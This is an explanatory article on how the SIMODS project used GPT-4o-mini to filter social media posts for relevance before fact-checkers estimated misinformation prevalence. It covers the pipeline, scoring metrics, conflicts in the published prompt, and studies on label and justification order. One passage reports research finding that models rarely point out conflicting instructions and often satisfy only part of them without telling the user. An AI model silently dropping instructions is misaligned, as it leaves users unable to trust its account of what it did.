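# Using a language model to select social media posts for misinformation review, and how far its relevance labels can be trusted

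## What does a relevance filter do before fact-checkers see a post?

People who study false content on social media usually start by searching a platform for a list of keywords and downloading the results, which can mean hundreds of thousands or even millions of posts. That is too many to read, and a good share of them are off-topic. Many teams now use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to do the first sorting. The model receives the text of one post and written instructions, called the prompt, and returns a relevance label, RELEVANT or IRRELEVANT, often with a sentence or two of justification. A relevance filter applies these labels to the whole collection and drops the posts marked irrelevant. Fact-checkers then read from what remains. The label doesn't indicate whether a post is true.

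One of the better documented filters comes from SIMODS (Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically), a European project that estimates how much mis/disinformation people see on the largest platforms. Mis/disinformation here means false or misleading content that may cause public harm, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback leads the project, with partners including the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya and three other fact-checking groups.

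### Why keyword searches bring in noise

A keyword search also returns posts that contain the keyword but are about something else. Science Feedback's first SIMODS report, *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, describes how posts sometimes used "Covid-19" only to mark a date. For example, a café owner's post that business has been slow "since Covid-19" would match the search without discussing the disease. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in collecting Reddit posts about social groups, because "black" can also refer to a side in a chess match and "disabled" to a feature in a software update. The paper adds that researchers who filter by keyword rarely report how many irrelevant posts get through.

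Narrower keywords return fewer irrelevant posts but miss relevant ones. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), a study of how teenagers experience AI, tried a strict keyword list on a month of posts. All 33 posts it found were about AI, but human readers confirmed 152 AI-related posts in the same pilot sample, so the list had caught only 21.7% of them. Broader keywords return more irrelevant posts, and how well they work can change over time. *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025) looked for posts about an OpenAI image generator, and the search term "openai" worked well for the first two weeks after the release but less well afterwards. The study therefore searched widely and used a language model to filter the results, which kept 47% of about 68,000 posts.

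SIMODS made a similar choice. Its fact-checkers tested each keyword on at least two platforms and kept it only if more than half of the results were relevant and on topic. A keyword could pass with nearly half of its results off topic, which is reasonable if a later step removes them.

Language models have made this filtering cheap. In *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of American immigration debates, the researchers ran a small open model over their keyword matches for $14.66 in total and had more than 4.6 million posts left to analyse. A filter cannot recover posts that the keywords missed, however. In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, the SIMODS statisticians Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested how much their results depended on the keyword list by repeatedly redrawing the keywords at random. For the Slovak posts,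 this widened the 95% interval around the estimated share of mis/disinformation from 6.5–8.8% to 4.5–16.7%.

### The SIMODS pipeline, step by step

The first SIMODS wave covered Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Fact-checkers drew up about 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half were neutral, such as "Zelensky" or "migrants", and the rest were either ambiguous ("vaccine side effects") or typical of misleading claims ("climate scam"). They included neutral words because searching only for suspicious phrases would reveal little about what ordinary users see.

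The team collected posts from 17 March to 13 April 2025. After removing duplicates, it had about 2.6 million posts with about 24 billion views in total. LinkedIn and X each contributed more than a million posts, while TikTok and YouTube each contributed only about 15,000. Only LinkedIn supplied a random sample of its public posts, so the filter had to process everything people post there, including job news, and not just unrelated posts that happened to match a keyword.

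The team then drew a random sample of up to 20,000 posts per platform and language and passed them to GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model. Science Feedback attributes the sampling to the cost of processing the full dataset. TikTok and YouTube each had fewer than 20,000 posts across all four languages, so sampling could not have removed any of them. The maximums for all platforms add up to just under 350,000 posts, so the model processed at most about 13% of the collection.

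For posts on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X, the model received the description (the text accompanying the post). For TikTok and YouTube, it received a transcript of the video. It therefore judged an Instagram reel by its caption and a TikTok video by its speech, without seeing the images in either case. This matters most on Instagram, where the team had also searched for keywords inside images. A post could be collected because of words that appeared only in its image, which the model never received.

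Science Feedback lists three possible labels: relevant, irrelevant and geographically irrelevant, the last for posts such as those in French about African politics. The prompt that Amarasinghe and colleagues published has only two, and counts distant local news as IRRELEVANT. The team deleted every post that the model did not mark relevant, so the result is the same with either set of labels. They had chosen a prompt after trying several versions on 250 posts.

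From the remaining posts, the team drew 500 per platform and country, 12,000 in all, and weighted the draw by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be drawn as one with 10,000. The weighting makes the sample resemble what people saw. The 12,000 posts make up less than half a percent of the collection but account for about 3.8 billion views, nearly a sixth of the total. Wrongly deleting a viral post therefore matters far more than wrongly deleting one that forty people saw, because the viral post would very probably have reached a fact-checker.

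Professional fact-checkers read the samples. One read all 500 posts for a given platform and country, and a second independently read 100 of them. They could choose among nine labels, including Mis/disinformation, Credible, Unverifiable (mostly opinion) and, once more, Irrelevant. The project's headline figure is prevalence, the share of posts in a defined set that contain mis/disinformation:

prevalence = Mis/disinformation ÷ (Mis/disinformation + Credible + Unverifiable) × 100

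This sum excludes posts that the fact-checkers marked Irrelevant. The fact-checkers therefore judge relevance a second time, but only for posts that the model kept. An irrelevant post that the model keeps takes up a minute or two of a fact-checker's time, whereas no later step allows a human to recover a relevant post that the model deletes.

Irrelevant posts that get past the filter still make the prevalence estimate less precise, because they take up places in the sample. If the true prevalence is 10%, a sample of 500 usable posts gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points either way. If half of the 500 turn out to be irrelevant, the margin grows to about 3.7 points. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* covers 3.3 million posts from October 2025. The team calls the automated step "not foolproof". They kept the same model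 and prompt so that the two waves would be comparable, but drew 600 posts per platform and language so that about 500 relevant ones would remain.

### Relevant, worth checking, false

It is easy to confuse whether a post concerns a matter of public importance, whether it contains a claim worth fact-checking, and whether that claim is false. A post can concern an important matter without containing a false claim or one worth checking, and a filter built on the wrong question will remove the wrong posts.

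SIMODS labels a post relevant if it adds to public debate about politics, science, health, the climate or another issue that directly affects people's lives or their understanding of society. Opinion and accurate news both qualify. In one example from the second report, the speaker in a YouTube video about Slovak laws offers only personal experience. The fact-checkers considered the video on topic but labelled it Unverifiable because it contained nothing they could verify.

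Check-worthiness, the second question, is narrower. CheckThat!, a series of research competitions on fact-checking software, has shaped much of the work on it. In *Overview of CheckThat! 2020* (2020), a tweet counted as worth checking only if it contained a factual claim and annotators thought a professional fact-checker should verify it. Even among the heavily retweeted posts the organisers had picked, only 34–43% qualified. *Overview of the CLEF--2021 CheckThat! Lab on Detecting Check-Worthy Claims* (2021) set out separate questions on whether a tweet makes a verifiable claim, whether it is harmful and whether it is of general interest. Some schemes also have a category for facts that nobody needs to check, such as "unimportant factual statement" in *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026).

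A yes-or-no label simplifies check-worthiness, which is a matter of degree. *MultiCW* (2026), a multilingual dataset of claims, treats check-worthiness as a continuum but uses two categories for practical reasons, counting a claim as check-worthy if it matters for public welfare or is likely to cause controversy. Fact-checkers also disagree about which claims to check. In *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness*, Liu, Gwizdka and Lease (2024) watched 16 fact-checkers choose claims with a tool that let them weight four criteria: verifiable, likely harmful, likely false and of public interest. Six said that a claim had to be verifiable before anything else counted. Three fact-checkers from India put harm first, even when there was no checkable fact. Participants found "likely false" the hardest of the four criteria to spot.

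That last result is one reason to keep falsity out of the filter. Another is that most relevant posts are not false. In the first SIMODS wave, misinformation prevalence was highest on TikTok, at about 20%, and was about 2% on LinkedIn. SIMODS did use GPT-4o-mini to estimate falsity in a separate part of the project, to find accounts that repeatedly spread misleading content. The model scored each post from 0 to 10, and fact-checkers made the final decision about each account. They agreed with the model on about 62% of the accounts it placed in the low-credibility group. Science Feedback found the scores useful for pointing reviewers to suspicious posts, but of limited reliability for judging a single post.

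Confusing the first two questions, whether a post is publicly important and whether it makes a verifiable claim, would also distort the prevalence figure. Suppose that of 100 posts on public affairs, 10 are mis/disinformation, 50 are credible and 40 are opinion. Prevalence is 10%. A filter that required a checkable claim would remove the opinion posts and raise prevalence to 10 out of 60, or 16.7%, although nothing on the platform had changed. Opinion is common in the real data. In the first wave's X sample, 27% of posts were credible and 31.5% were problematic (false, borderline or abusive), which leaves roughly four in ten as Unverifiable. The published SIMODS prompt combines elements of both questions, covering verifiable claims as well as public importance.

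Researchers separated relevance from truth before they had language models to do the sorting. In *Two-Stage Classifier for COVID-19 Misinformation Detection Using BERT*, Faisal and Mahendra (2022) studied Indonesian tweets about the pandemic. Two annotators first read 4,500 tweets and decided whether each was in Indonesian, was on topic and made a verifiable factual claim. They marked 45.76% irrelevant, even though every tweet had already matched keywords taken from known false claims about Covid-19. Annotators then judged the truth of the remaining 2,441, of which 1,632 were true and 404 were misinformation. The irrelevant tweets were largely reminders about masks and other health precautions, many of which SIMODS might well have kept under its broader definition.

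### How to score a filter

Researchers test a filter by comparing its labels with the labels people gave the same posts, which are called reference labels. As an invented example, suppose a model labels 20,000 posts, half of which people labelled relevant. The model keeps 90% of the relevant posts and wrongly keeps 15% of the irrelevant ones.

| | Model: RELEVANT (kept) | Model: IRRELEVANT (discarded) | Total |
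|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: relevant | 9,000 true positives | 1,000 false negatives | 10,000 |
| Humans: irrelevant | 1,500 false positives | 8,500 true negatives | 10,000 |
| Total | 10,500 | 9,500 | 20,000 |

A false positive is an irrelevant post that the filter keeps. One example from the immigration study was a post about Canadian elections that happened to mention its author's immigrant background. A false negative is a relevant post that the filter discards. Three common scores come straight from the table:

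- Recall is the share of posts humans mark relevant that the model also marks relevant: 9,000 ÷ 10,000 = 90%.
- Precision is the share of posts the model marks relevant that humans also mark relevant: 9,000 ÷ 10,500 = 85.7%.
- Accuracy is the share of all posts on which model and humans agree: 17,500 ÷ 20,000 = 87.5%.

Accuracy flatters a labeller, because two people who tossed coins would still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

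κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, humans mark 50% of the posts relevant and the model marks 52.5%. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both would be "relevant" for 0.50 × 0.525 of the posts and both "irrelevant" for 0.50 × 0.475, a total of 0.50. The observed agreement is 0.875, so kappa is (0.875 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance alone.

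Some of these scores depend on the share of relevant posts in the collection, even when the model's error rates stay the same. If only 2,000 of 20,000 posts are relevant, the model keeps 1,800 of them and 2,700 irrelevant ones. Recall is still 90% and accuracy is almost unchanged at 85.5%, but precision falls to 40% and kappa to 0.48. A precision or kappa figure therefore means little without the share of relevant posts in the test set, and a keyword list that collects more irrelevant posts will make the same filter look worse.

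It also matters which label a score describes. When relevant posts are rare, a filter can have high precision for the irrelevant label and still discard many relevant posts. *Students' Perceptions of Peer Grading* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, reports a precision of 99.0% for the irrelevant label, meaning that its model was almost always right when it called something irrelevant. In the invented collection with 2,000 relevant posts, the model's precision for that label is similar, at 98.7%, because about 15,300 of the 15,500 posts it discards are irrelevant. The other 200 or so are a tenth of the relevant posts, and only recall for the relevant label shows that loss.

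Recall is the hardest of these scores to measure, because someone has to look for relevant posts among those the filter rejected. In the pilot in *AI Is Turning Too Human*, for example, the team tried a language model as well as its keyword list. The model flagged 297 posts, and human readers confirmed 152 of them, a precision of 51.2%. Because the model had selected every post in the pilot sample, the sample could show what the keywords missed but not what the model missed.

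The flip rate, which can be measured without human labels, is the share of posts whose label changes when the prompt or model changes, or when the same model is run again with the same prompt. If 600 of the 20,000 posts get a different label on a second run, the flip rate is 3%. A low flip rate shows that the labels are stable, but they can still be wrong.

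## What does the prompt tell the model to do?

Amarasinghe and colleagues print the full SIMODS prompt in an appendix. It is a little over 1,000 words long, and about a third of it is worked examples. It has a slot for a single post, so GPT-4o-mini would have received the whole prompt again for each of the roughly 350,000 posts, or about 350 million words of instructions in total.

### The parts of the prompt

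The team opens the prompt by giving the model the role of "an expert fact-checker" who examines posts "for accuracy and information quality", and instructs it to be rigorous and free from political bias. Prompt writers often begin with a role to set the model's point of view. This role fits the task only loosely, because none of the instructions after it concern accuracy.

The post's text comes next, without its date, account name, country or platform. Later instructions depend on whether the post is recent and whether it concerns Europe, and the model has to work out both from the text alone.

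The team then defines two terms. "Important issues" are topics likely to affect health or safety, civic participation or policy, economic decisions, or environmental risk, especially within the past five years. Older medical guidance, such as advice on vaccines, still counts. A "factual claim" is a verifiable statement about the world that the post states or strongly implies. "Verifiable" means that someone could check the statement, so false claims also qualify.

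After the definitions comes a decision process, which the model is to apply in order:

1. Find the subject of the post and any verifiable claims in the visible text. If there is no claim, the label is IRRELEVANT.
2. Check whether the claims concern health, public policy and social issues, public safety and current events, economics and consumer decisions, or the environment.
3. Apply the "impact test". Would a reasonable reader change their beliefs or actions in those areas after seeing the post? Would the effect stay within a small group or locality, or could it reach people anywhere, with more weight on Europe?

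Only the first step has a label. The prompt has no instructions for claims outside the listed areas or claims that matter only in a single town, so the model has to infer how to handle them.

The prompt contains two long lists that probably determine how the model labels most posts. The RELEVANT list has 13 entries. Some name topics, such as health or elections. Others cover kinds of post that a model could easily misjudge, including satire that asserts real facts, personal health stories that give advice, conspiracy theories, calls for harassment, and decisions by institutions, including sports bodies. The IRRELEVANT list has nine entries, including entertainment, purely emotional diary posts, donation appeals without a factual claim, obituaries, links with no visible claim, very local news from outside Europe, and promotional posts.

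For uncertain cases, the prompt adds a tie-breaker that repeats the impact test in nearly the same words but leaves out the part about locality. It can't help much when the impact test itself caused the uncertainty. It does force the model to decide, without the "Don't know" option that the fact-checkers had when they later read the posts.

The prompt then lists two exceptions. Posts that incite harassment or hint at a conspiracy are RELEVANT even if they contain no checkable claim. Short and hashtag-only posts can be RELEVANT if their few words point to an important issue. This second exception seems to conflict with an earlier entry that excludes extremely short posts.

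The model must reply in JSON, a text format with named fields. The first field, "classification", holds the relevance label. The "justification" field holds one or two sentences naming the key claim, the area it affects, and why it does or doesn't matter. Because the format is fixed, the team's software could pick out the label and drop a post without anyone reading the reply.

The prompt ends with 18 examples, ten labelled RELEVANT and eight IRRELEVANT. They show the model how to apply the general rules to specific posts, and some pair similar posts that have different labels. For example, an advert for a seminar is RELEVANT if it says that a vaccine causes infertility, and IRRELEVANT if it gives only the day and a link to details. Eight examples quote French posts, and none quotes a post in Polish, Slovak or Spanish. No example shows a post that incites harassment or one that insinuates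 something without claiming it, although these are the cases where the model has to set aside the first step.

### Three posts worked by hand

Three of the team's own examples make good tests, because the intended label is known.

In the first post, a cancer patient writes that chemotherapy regimen X works better than Y and that others should avoid Y because of its side effects. The post makes two verifiable claims, one about how well the treatments work and one about side effects. Both concern health, and a reader with cancer might act on them, wherever that reader lives. The RELEVANT list includes personal health stories that compare treatments or recommend actions. The closest entry on the IRRELEVANT list covers diary posts, but only those that give no advice. Every rule supports the label RELEVANT, which is the label the team chose. If the same patient had written only that the third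 round of treatment was exhausting, the post would have been IRRELEVANT.

The second is a French advert that describes a deodorant as alcohol-free, "compatible" with pregnancy and breastfeeding, and effective for 48 hours. These claims can be checked, and the one about pregnancy and breastfeeding bears on health and might lead a pregnant reader to buy the product. The advert fits an entry on the RELEVANT list for promotions that contain a verifiable claim about an important issue. But it also fits the last entry on the IRRELEVANT list, which covers posts that are promotional in intent, even if they touch on important issues. The team labels it RELEVANT, as a safety claim aimed at "a health-sensitive population".

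The third post reports that Cagnes-sur-Mer, a town on the French Riviera, is using noise radars to reduce nuisance. The claim is verifiable and concerns local government and the environment. The impact test is harder to apply, because few readers outside the town would change what they think or do, but the instruction to put more weight on Europe favors the post. The lists are clearer, since concrete policy changes are RELEVANT and the exclusion for very local news covers only places outside Europe. The team's label is again RELEVANT.

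Almost anyone who followed the instructions would give the cancer story the same label. The labels for the other two depend on which rule the reader treats as decisive, and without the worked examples, careful people could reasonably disagree.

### Where the rules collide

The clearest conflict is over promotions. The blanket exclusion names "jobs, company policies, corporate events etc.", which could be read as covering corporate publicity but not product adverts. However, the team's reason for the exclusion is promotional intent, which a deodorant advert certainly has. The deodorant example shows the model how to label that advert and any post it treats as similar. It is less help with, say, an energy company's post that its new wind farm will power 50,000 homes and that it is hiring engineers. That post makes a checkable claim about energy but is also meant to promote the company.

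Such posts aren't rare in the SIMODS data. For the second wave, LinkedIn gave Science Feedback up to 200,000 posts per language from business accounts, as well as posts from individuals. The rule also matters for health, which made up about 43% of the mis/disinformation the fact-checkers found in that wave. If the model followed the blanket exclusion, it would discard an advert claiming that a supplement cures diabetes before any fact-checker saw it.

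The rules on claims also conflict, but here the team says which one takes precedence. The first step labels any post without a verifiable claim IRRELEVANT. The RELEVANT list also starts by requiring such a claim, but then includes inflammatory posts and insinuations about institutions, which need not contain one. The exceptions section repeats that both kinds are RELEVANT without a claim. A person would easily read this as a rule with exceptions, but a model that applied the steps strictly in order would label such posts IRRELEVANT before reaching the exceptions. The justification field also fits these posts badly, because the model has to name a key claim even when the post has none.

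Taken literally, the rules also treat opinion unevenly. The post "This health minister is a disappointment" makes no checkable claim and hints at no cover-up, so it is probably IRRELEVANT, but "What is the health minister hiding from us?" is RELEVANT because it insinuates something. Fact-checkers might well label the second post Borderline, the SIMODS category for content that feeds a misleading narrative without an outright falsehood. In the second wave, about 43% of posts on TikTok were problematic, a SIMODS total that includes Borderline posts. A filter that kept suspicious opinion and dropped milder opinion would raise that figure.

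GPT-4o-mini does not seem to have applied the claim rule strictly. If it had, few opinion posts would have reached the fact-checkers, but such posts made up much of the first wave's X sample. The model may have read claims into those posts or let the later entries override the first step. The fact-checkers also changed their own standard, counting opinion posts as relevant when they labelled the final sample but not when they tested keywords.

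The rules on local news conflict less than they first appear to, because the exclusion applies only outside Europe. In the example for that exclusion, the head of a Colombian town talks about rising crime there, and the team labels the post IRRELEVANT because the effect stays in the town. The effect of the noise radars stays in Cagnes-sur-Mer too. The difference is the continent, which suits a project about Europe, but the impact test as written would count against both posts.

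The prompt is also inconsistent about history. Posts about the past are IRRELEVANT unless they assert something with present-day consequences, and a French post on the Mongol invasions is labelled IRRELEVANT for that reason. But a post saying that Hitler painted and learned oratory in his youth is RELEVANT, although it asserts nothing about the present either. The team explains that Hitler still has a following, and the RELEVANT list includes history that strongly influences today's politics or beliefs. The model therefore has to decide which historical figures still matter, and it could label a post about Napoleon or Franco either way.

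### Which rule wins when two conflict?

The existing research on this question did not test GPT-4o-mini with these rules. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave pairs of contradictory instructions to 14 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. For example, the two instructions might require different capitalization for a name. When both instructions were in the same message, the models followed the earlier one in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, that advantage shrank sharply and often reversed.

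OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* suggests the opposite. OpenAI says that when two instructions in a prompt conflict, GPT-4.1 usually follows the later one. GPT-4.1 is newer than the model SIMODS used, and OpenAI says it follows instructions more literally than its predecessors, which were more inclined to guess what the writer meant.

In the SIMODS prompt, the rule that admits promotions with a claim comes before the rule that excludes promotional intent. A model that favours earlier instructions would therefore keep the wind farm post, and one that favours later instructions would delete it. Both would label the deodorant advert RELEVANT, because the team's worked example comes after both rules and gives it that label. For insinuation, the first model would apply the rule requiring a claim, and the second would apply the exception near the end of the prompt. Laddha and colleagues tested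 short, direct contradictions, while the SIMODS rules overlap only partly and can be hundreds of words apart, so neither finding can be applied to SIMODS with much confidence. Finding out how GPT-4o-mini settles these conflicts would require running it on posts chosen to trigger them.

The model would also be unlikely to point out the problem. Laddha and colleagues searched replies for telltale phrases and found that the models flagged or hedged a conflict in at most 2.9% of them. *ConInstruct* (2025), a test of how models handle contradictory constraints, found that commercial models were good at detecting a conflict when asked to look for one, but often satisfied only part of the instructions without telling the user. In SIMODS the model had even less chance to object, because it could return only one of two labels and a sentence or two about the post. If it chose to delete the wind farm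 advert, it would probably give as its reason that the post is promotional, which is true.

Some of the conflicts may come from the order in which SIMODS added its rules. Science Feedback revised the prompt on its 250 test posts while fact-checkers checked the results, and several rules in the final text look like later additions. The personal health rule appears twice in different words, and a few rules are in quotation marks, as if someone had pasted them in. Adding a rule for each mistake is a natural way to improve a prompt, but new rules can easily contradict older ones. OpenAI advises developers whose prompt isn't working well to look for conflicting instructions and examples before adding new examples.

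### Three categories in the reports, two in the prompt

The printed prompt has only two labels, so it could not have sorted posts into "geographically irrelevant", the third category in the SIMODS reports. The public description must therefore leave something out. The model may have marked these posts IRRELEVANT, and the team may have reported them separately for clarity. The team may equally have used another version of the prompt, or a separate step for geography. A change between the two waves would not explain the mismatch, because the prompt stayed the same and the second report still lists three categories.

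The number of labels would not by itself change which posts the team deleted, but the definitions also differ. The reports rule out posts in French about African politics and posts in Spanish about political developments in South America. The printed prompt excludes news only if it is "very local", lies entirely outside Europe and has no effect on anyone elsewhere. A French post about a presidential election in Senegal is not very local and makes verifiable claims about government. Only the impact test's instruction to put more weight on Europe counts against it. The reports' third category also covers posts in the wrong language. The prompt has no rule for these, although the team removed other languages separately when it cleaned the data.

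The team remarked that the automated step was "not foolproof" on geography, and fact-checkers had to mark leftover posts about Latin America or French-speaking Africa as Irrelevant by hand. If the printed prompt is the one the team ran, some of those posts may not have been model errors, since the prompt's rules arguably allowed them.

The accounts also differ on how much people did at this stage. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the model supported "the manual filtering of irrelevant content", while Science Feedback's reports describe no manual check of individual posts here. From the published text alone, a reader can safely infer the general standard that SIMODS applied and run the prompt on new posts, but cannot reproduce the geographic boundary with confidence or tell which posts the team dropped because of it. Because the prompt has just two labels, only the justification field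 would record that a post was dropped for geographic reasons.

### One sentence, one paragraph, one codebook

*How Growing Toxicity Manifests* used a much shorter prompt. For the American immigration debates, the whole instruction was "Is this tweet about immigration? Answer with either 'Yes' or 'No.'" Tweets that got a yes went on to a second question in the same form, about whether the tweet was in a US context. The prompts included no role, definition, example or justification.

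A question this short leaves the meaning of "about immigration" to the model. Its mistakes were mostly false positives. For example, it accepted a post about photographing the annual migration of birds. On the second question, it assigned a complaint about government spending on hotels for illegal immigrants to the United States, though the complaint could just as well have come from Britain. The researchers considered these errors tolerable because their later analysis groups posts by topic and would probably separate out the irrelevant ones. SIMODS has no such step before posts reach the fact-checkers, so its team had more reason to be explicit in its prompt.

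Asking about topic and country separately has an advantage over the SIMODS design. Each post that passes the topic question gets a separate answer about country, so the researchers can count how many posts each question removed and test each question on its own.

Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *#MakeBeefGreatAgain*, studied posts about Make America Healthy Again (MAHA), the slogan of Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s health campaign. Their search also returned unrelated posts, because "maha" is a Hindi prefix meaning "great" and a common Arabic name for women. Their prompt to GPT-5.1, a paragraph of about 90 words, counts a post as relevant if it refers to the movement, to people such as Donald Trump or Kennedy, to institutions such as Congress or the drug regulator, or to health and wellbeing. It tells the model to return 1 or 0 without an explanation.

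This standard is much looser than the SIMODS one. A post that only cheers for Trump qualifies, and it doesn't have to make a claim or affect anyone's decisions. That suits a study of how people use a slogan. But of the 41,819 posts that remained, 81.3% had nothing to do with any of the campaign's five stated priorities, and a team looking for claims to fact-check would find most of the posts useless.

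To sort the remaining posts by priority, Xue and colleagues wrote a prompt much closer to a codebook, the manual that researchers give to human coders. It has numbered categories, each with a definition and a list of typical words, and it includes the text of the campaign's agenda. It also has rules for topics that fit more than one category. For example, a post about pesticides goes under farming if it discusses them as a farming practice and under environmental toxins if it presents them as pollution.

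The SIMODS rules on promotions need such a sentence. The team could write, for example, that an advert making a checkable health claim is RELEVANT and that all other promotion is IRRELEVANT. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI says one firm, clear sentence is almost always enough to correct unwanted behaviour. The change would make SIMODS waves harder to compare, because a third wave filtered under the new sentence could differ from the first two even if nothing on the platforms had changed.

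## Does asking for a justification change the label, or explain it?

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the prompt and the tokens already written, and the model cannot change earlier tokens. In the SIMODS reply, the label comes before the justification, so GPT-4o-mini's justification could not change the label.

### Label first or justification first

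Written as probabilities, with the vertical bar meaning "given", the two possible orders are:

- Label first: P(label | prompt, post), then P(justification | prompt, post, label)
- Justification first: P(justification | prompt, post), then P(label | prompt, post, justification)

A label written before its justification depends only on the prompt and the post, but a label written after it also depends on what the justification mentions. For example, a model that writes the label first might mark the post about a wind farm for 50,000 homes, which also mentions hiring, RELEVANT in 55% of runs (the percentages here are invented). If the model writes the justification first, it might begin with the 50,000 homes in 70% of runs and then choose RELEVANT 95% of the time. In the other 30%, it might begin with the hiring and then choose RELEVANT only 10% of the time. The post would then pass the filter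 in 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 69.5% of runs, with no change to the post or the rules.

The SIMODS prompt sets out a three-step decision process but requires the reply to begin with the label, so the model cannot write out the steps before giving the label.

Asking for a justification can affect the label even when the model writes the justification after the label, because the request is part of the prompt. In SIMODS, the prompt told GPT-4o-mini to name the key claim. This instruction might, for instance, have made the model a little stricter about posts that contain no claim.

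Reasoning models produce a long stretch of working before their visible reply, so the label can benefit from that working even if it is the first field of the JSON. The justification that follows the label is a short account for the reader, and it might not match the working. GPT-4o-mini is not a reasoning model, so in SIMODS the label came straight after the prompt.

### What the request does to the labels

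The main experiment on this is in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024). A later version, *What's in a Prompt?* (2025), added GPT-4o. The figures below come from the earlier version, which tested GPT-3.5-turbo (called ChatGPT in the paper), Google's PaLM 2, and Falcon-7B, a small open model. All three were out by June 2023, about a year before GPT-4o-mini, and are now several generations old.

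The models labelled 8,666 texts in four tasks: whether a social media comment is toxic, how positive a film review is, whether a tweet supports or denies a rumour, and how a headline about gun violence frames the story. The prompts varied in whether they defined the labels, whether they asked for a label or a numerical score, whether they asked for an explanation, and whether they were full-length or shortened. Combining these options gave 16 prompts per task (eight for the film reviews, which had no definitions), and the models produced 362,928 labels in all.

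Asking for an explanation made some models more compliant, meaning that more of their replies contained a usable label. Falcon's compliance rose from 34% to 55% on rumours and from 39% to 64% on headlines, and PaLM 2's rose from 78% to 92% on film reviews. ChatGPT's was above 90% on every task with or without the request. On toxicity, which like relevance has only two labels, asking made almost no difference to the compliance of any of the three. A team that uses a current model for a two-label task therefore has little compliance to gain by asking for explanations.

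The effect on accuracy had no consistent direction:

| Task (number of labels) | ChatGPT, no explanation | ChatGPT, explanation | PaLM 2, no explanation | PaLM 2, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (2) | 71.3% | 71.2% | 82.7% | 81.1% |
| Film reviews (5) | 46.1% | 36.2% | 50.3% | 55.7% |
| Rumours (4) | 59.6% | 63.7% | 62.6% | 60.0% |
| Headlines (9) | 67.0% | 54.9% | 56.3% | 68.0% |

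On headlines, the same request lowered ChatGPT's score by 12 points and raised PaLM 2's by almost as much. PaLM 2's gain deserves less weight, because the model gave a usable reply about a fifth of the time and the team scored only those replies.

Asking for an explanation changed the distribution of labels more than it changed their accuracy. Without an explanation, ChatGPT labelled 19.7% of the film reviews neutral, close to the human annotators' 17.6%. When asked to explain its labels, it labelled 54.4% neutral, which would have greatly changed any estimate of public opinion based on them.

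The full-length prompts told the model to put its answer on the first line and the explanation on the second, which is the SIMODS order. Where the model obeyed, the text of the explanation cannot have changed the label, so the request for one must have. However, I would not attribute the whole shift to the request, because some of the shortened prompts were vague about the order, and the comparison averages over prompts that asked for numerical scores and prompts that asked for labels. Atreja and colleagues leave the cause of the shift open.

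A relevance label has no neutral option, so a shift of that size is unlikely in a filter like the SIMODS one. ChatGPT's accuracy on toxicity was the same with and without an explanation, which is reassuring, but accuracy can stay the same while labels change in both directions. Even a small shift matters at this scale, because if asking for an explanation changed the labels of 5% of 350,000 posts, 17,500 posts would be affected. In the 2025 version of their paper, which includes GPT-4o, Atreja and colleagues still warn that asking for an explanation can change the distribution of labels a great deal.

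Newer models differ in how much a request for an explanation changes their answers. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models choose between gambles and asked for no explanation, one sentence, or a short mathematical argument. More than half of the reasoning models chose much the same way under all three conditions. The conversational models, which would include GPT-4o-mini, were more sensitive. A one-sentence explanation usually brought their choices closer to those with the highest expected payoff, and a mathematical one often undid some of the gain. Choosing between gambles is very different from labelling posts, and Ge and colleagues did not separate explaining before the choice from explaining after it.

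### Moving the explanation in front of the label

Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, tested a reasoning field placed before the label. The task was to sort 48 short workplace messages by the structure of their argument, such as a conclusion followed by a reason. The four categories had made-up names like "tomil" and "varek", so a model could do well only by applying the definitions. The definitions were in the schema, the formal description of the JSON fields that a developer sends with the prompt.

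Adding the reasoning field raised GPT-4.1's score from 77.1% to 97.9%, GPT-5.4's without reasoning from 80% to 100%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 53.8% to 77.5%. Several stronger models already scored at or near 100% without it. The gain would probably be smaller for a filter like the SIMODS one, whose definitions are in the prompt. With the definitions in the system prompt and no reasoning field, GPT-4.1 scored 89.6%, about eight points below its score with the field, a difference of four messages out of 48.

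In Lin's test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, switching on the model's own reasoning did not improve its accuracy (81.7%, against 82.9% without), but adding a reasoning field before the label raised it to 99.2%. A team that moves to a reasoning model therefore can't assume that the order of the fields no longer matters. Lin did not test a reasoning field placed after the label, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from the field's position or from having the extra field.

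Other evidence on order is more limited. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that making a model state its conclusion first cancelled the benefit of a prompt designed to make it reason, but the test used a single puzzle. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that models judged chatbot answers better with reasoning on than off. By contrast, *AnnoLLM* (2023) found no improvement when its worked examples gave the explanation before the answer instead of after it. That study is old, but its task, judging how relevant a keyword was to a search query, is closer to that of a relevance filter.

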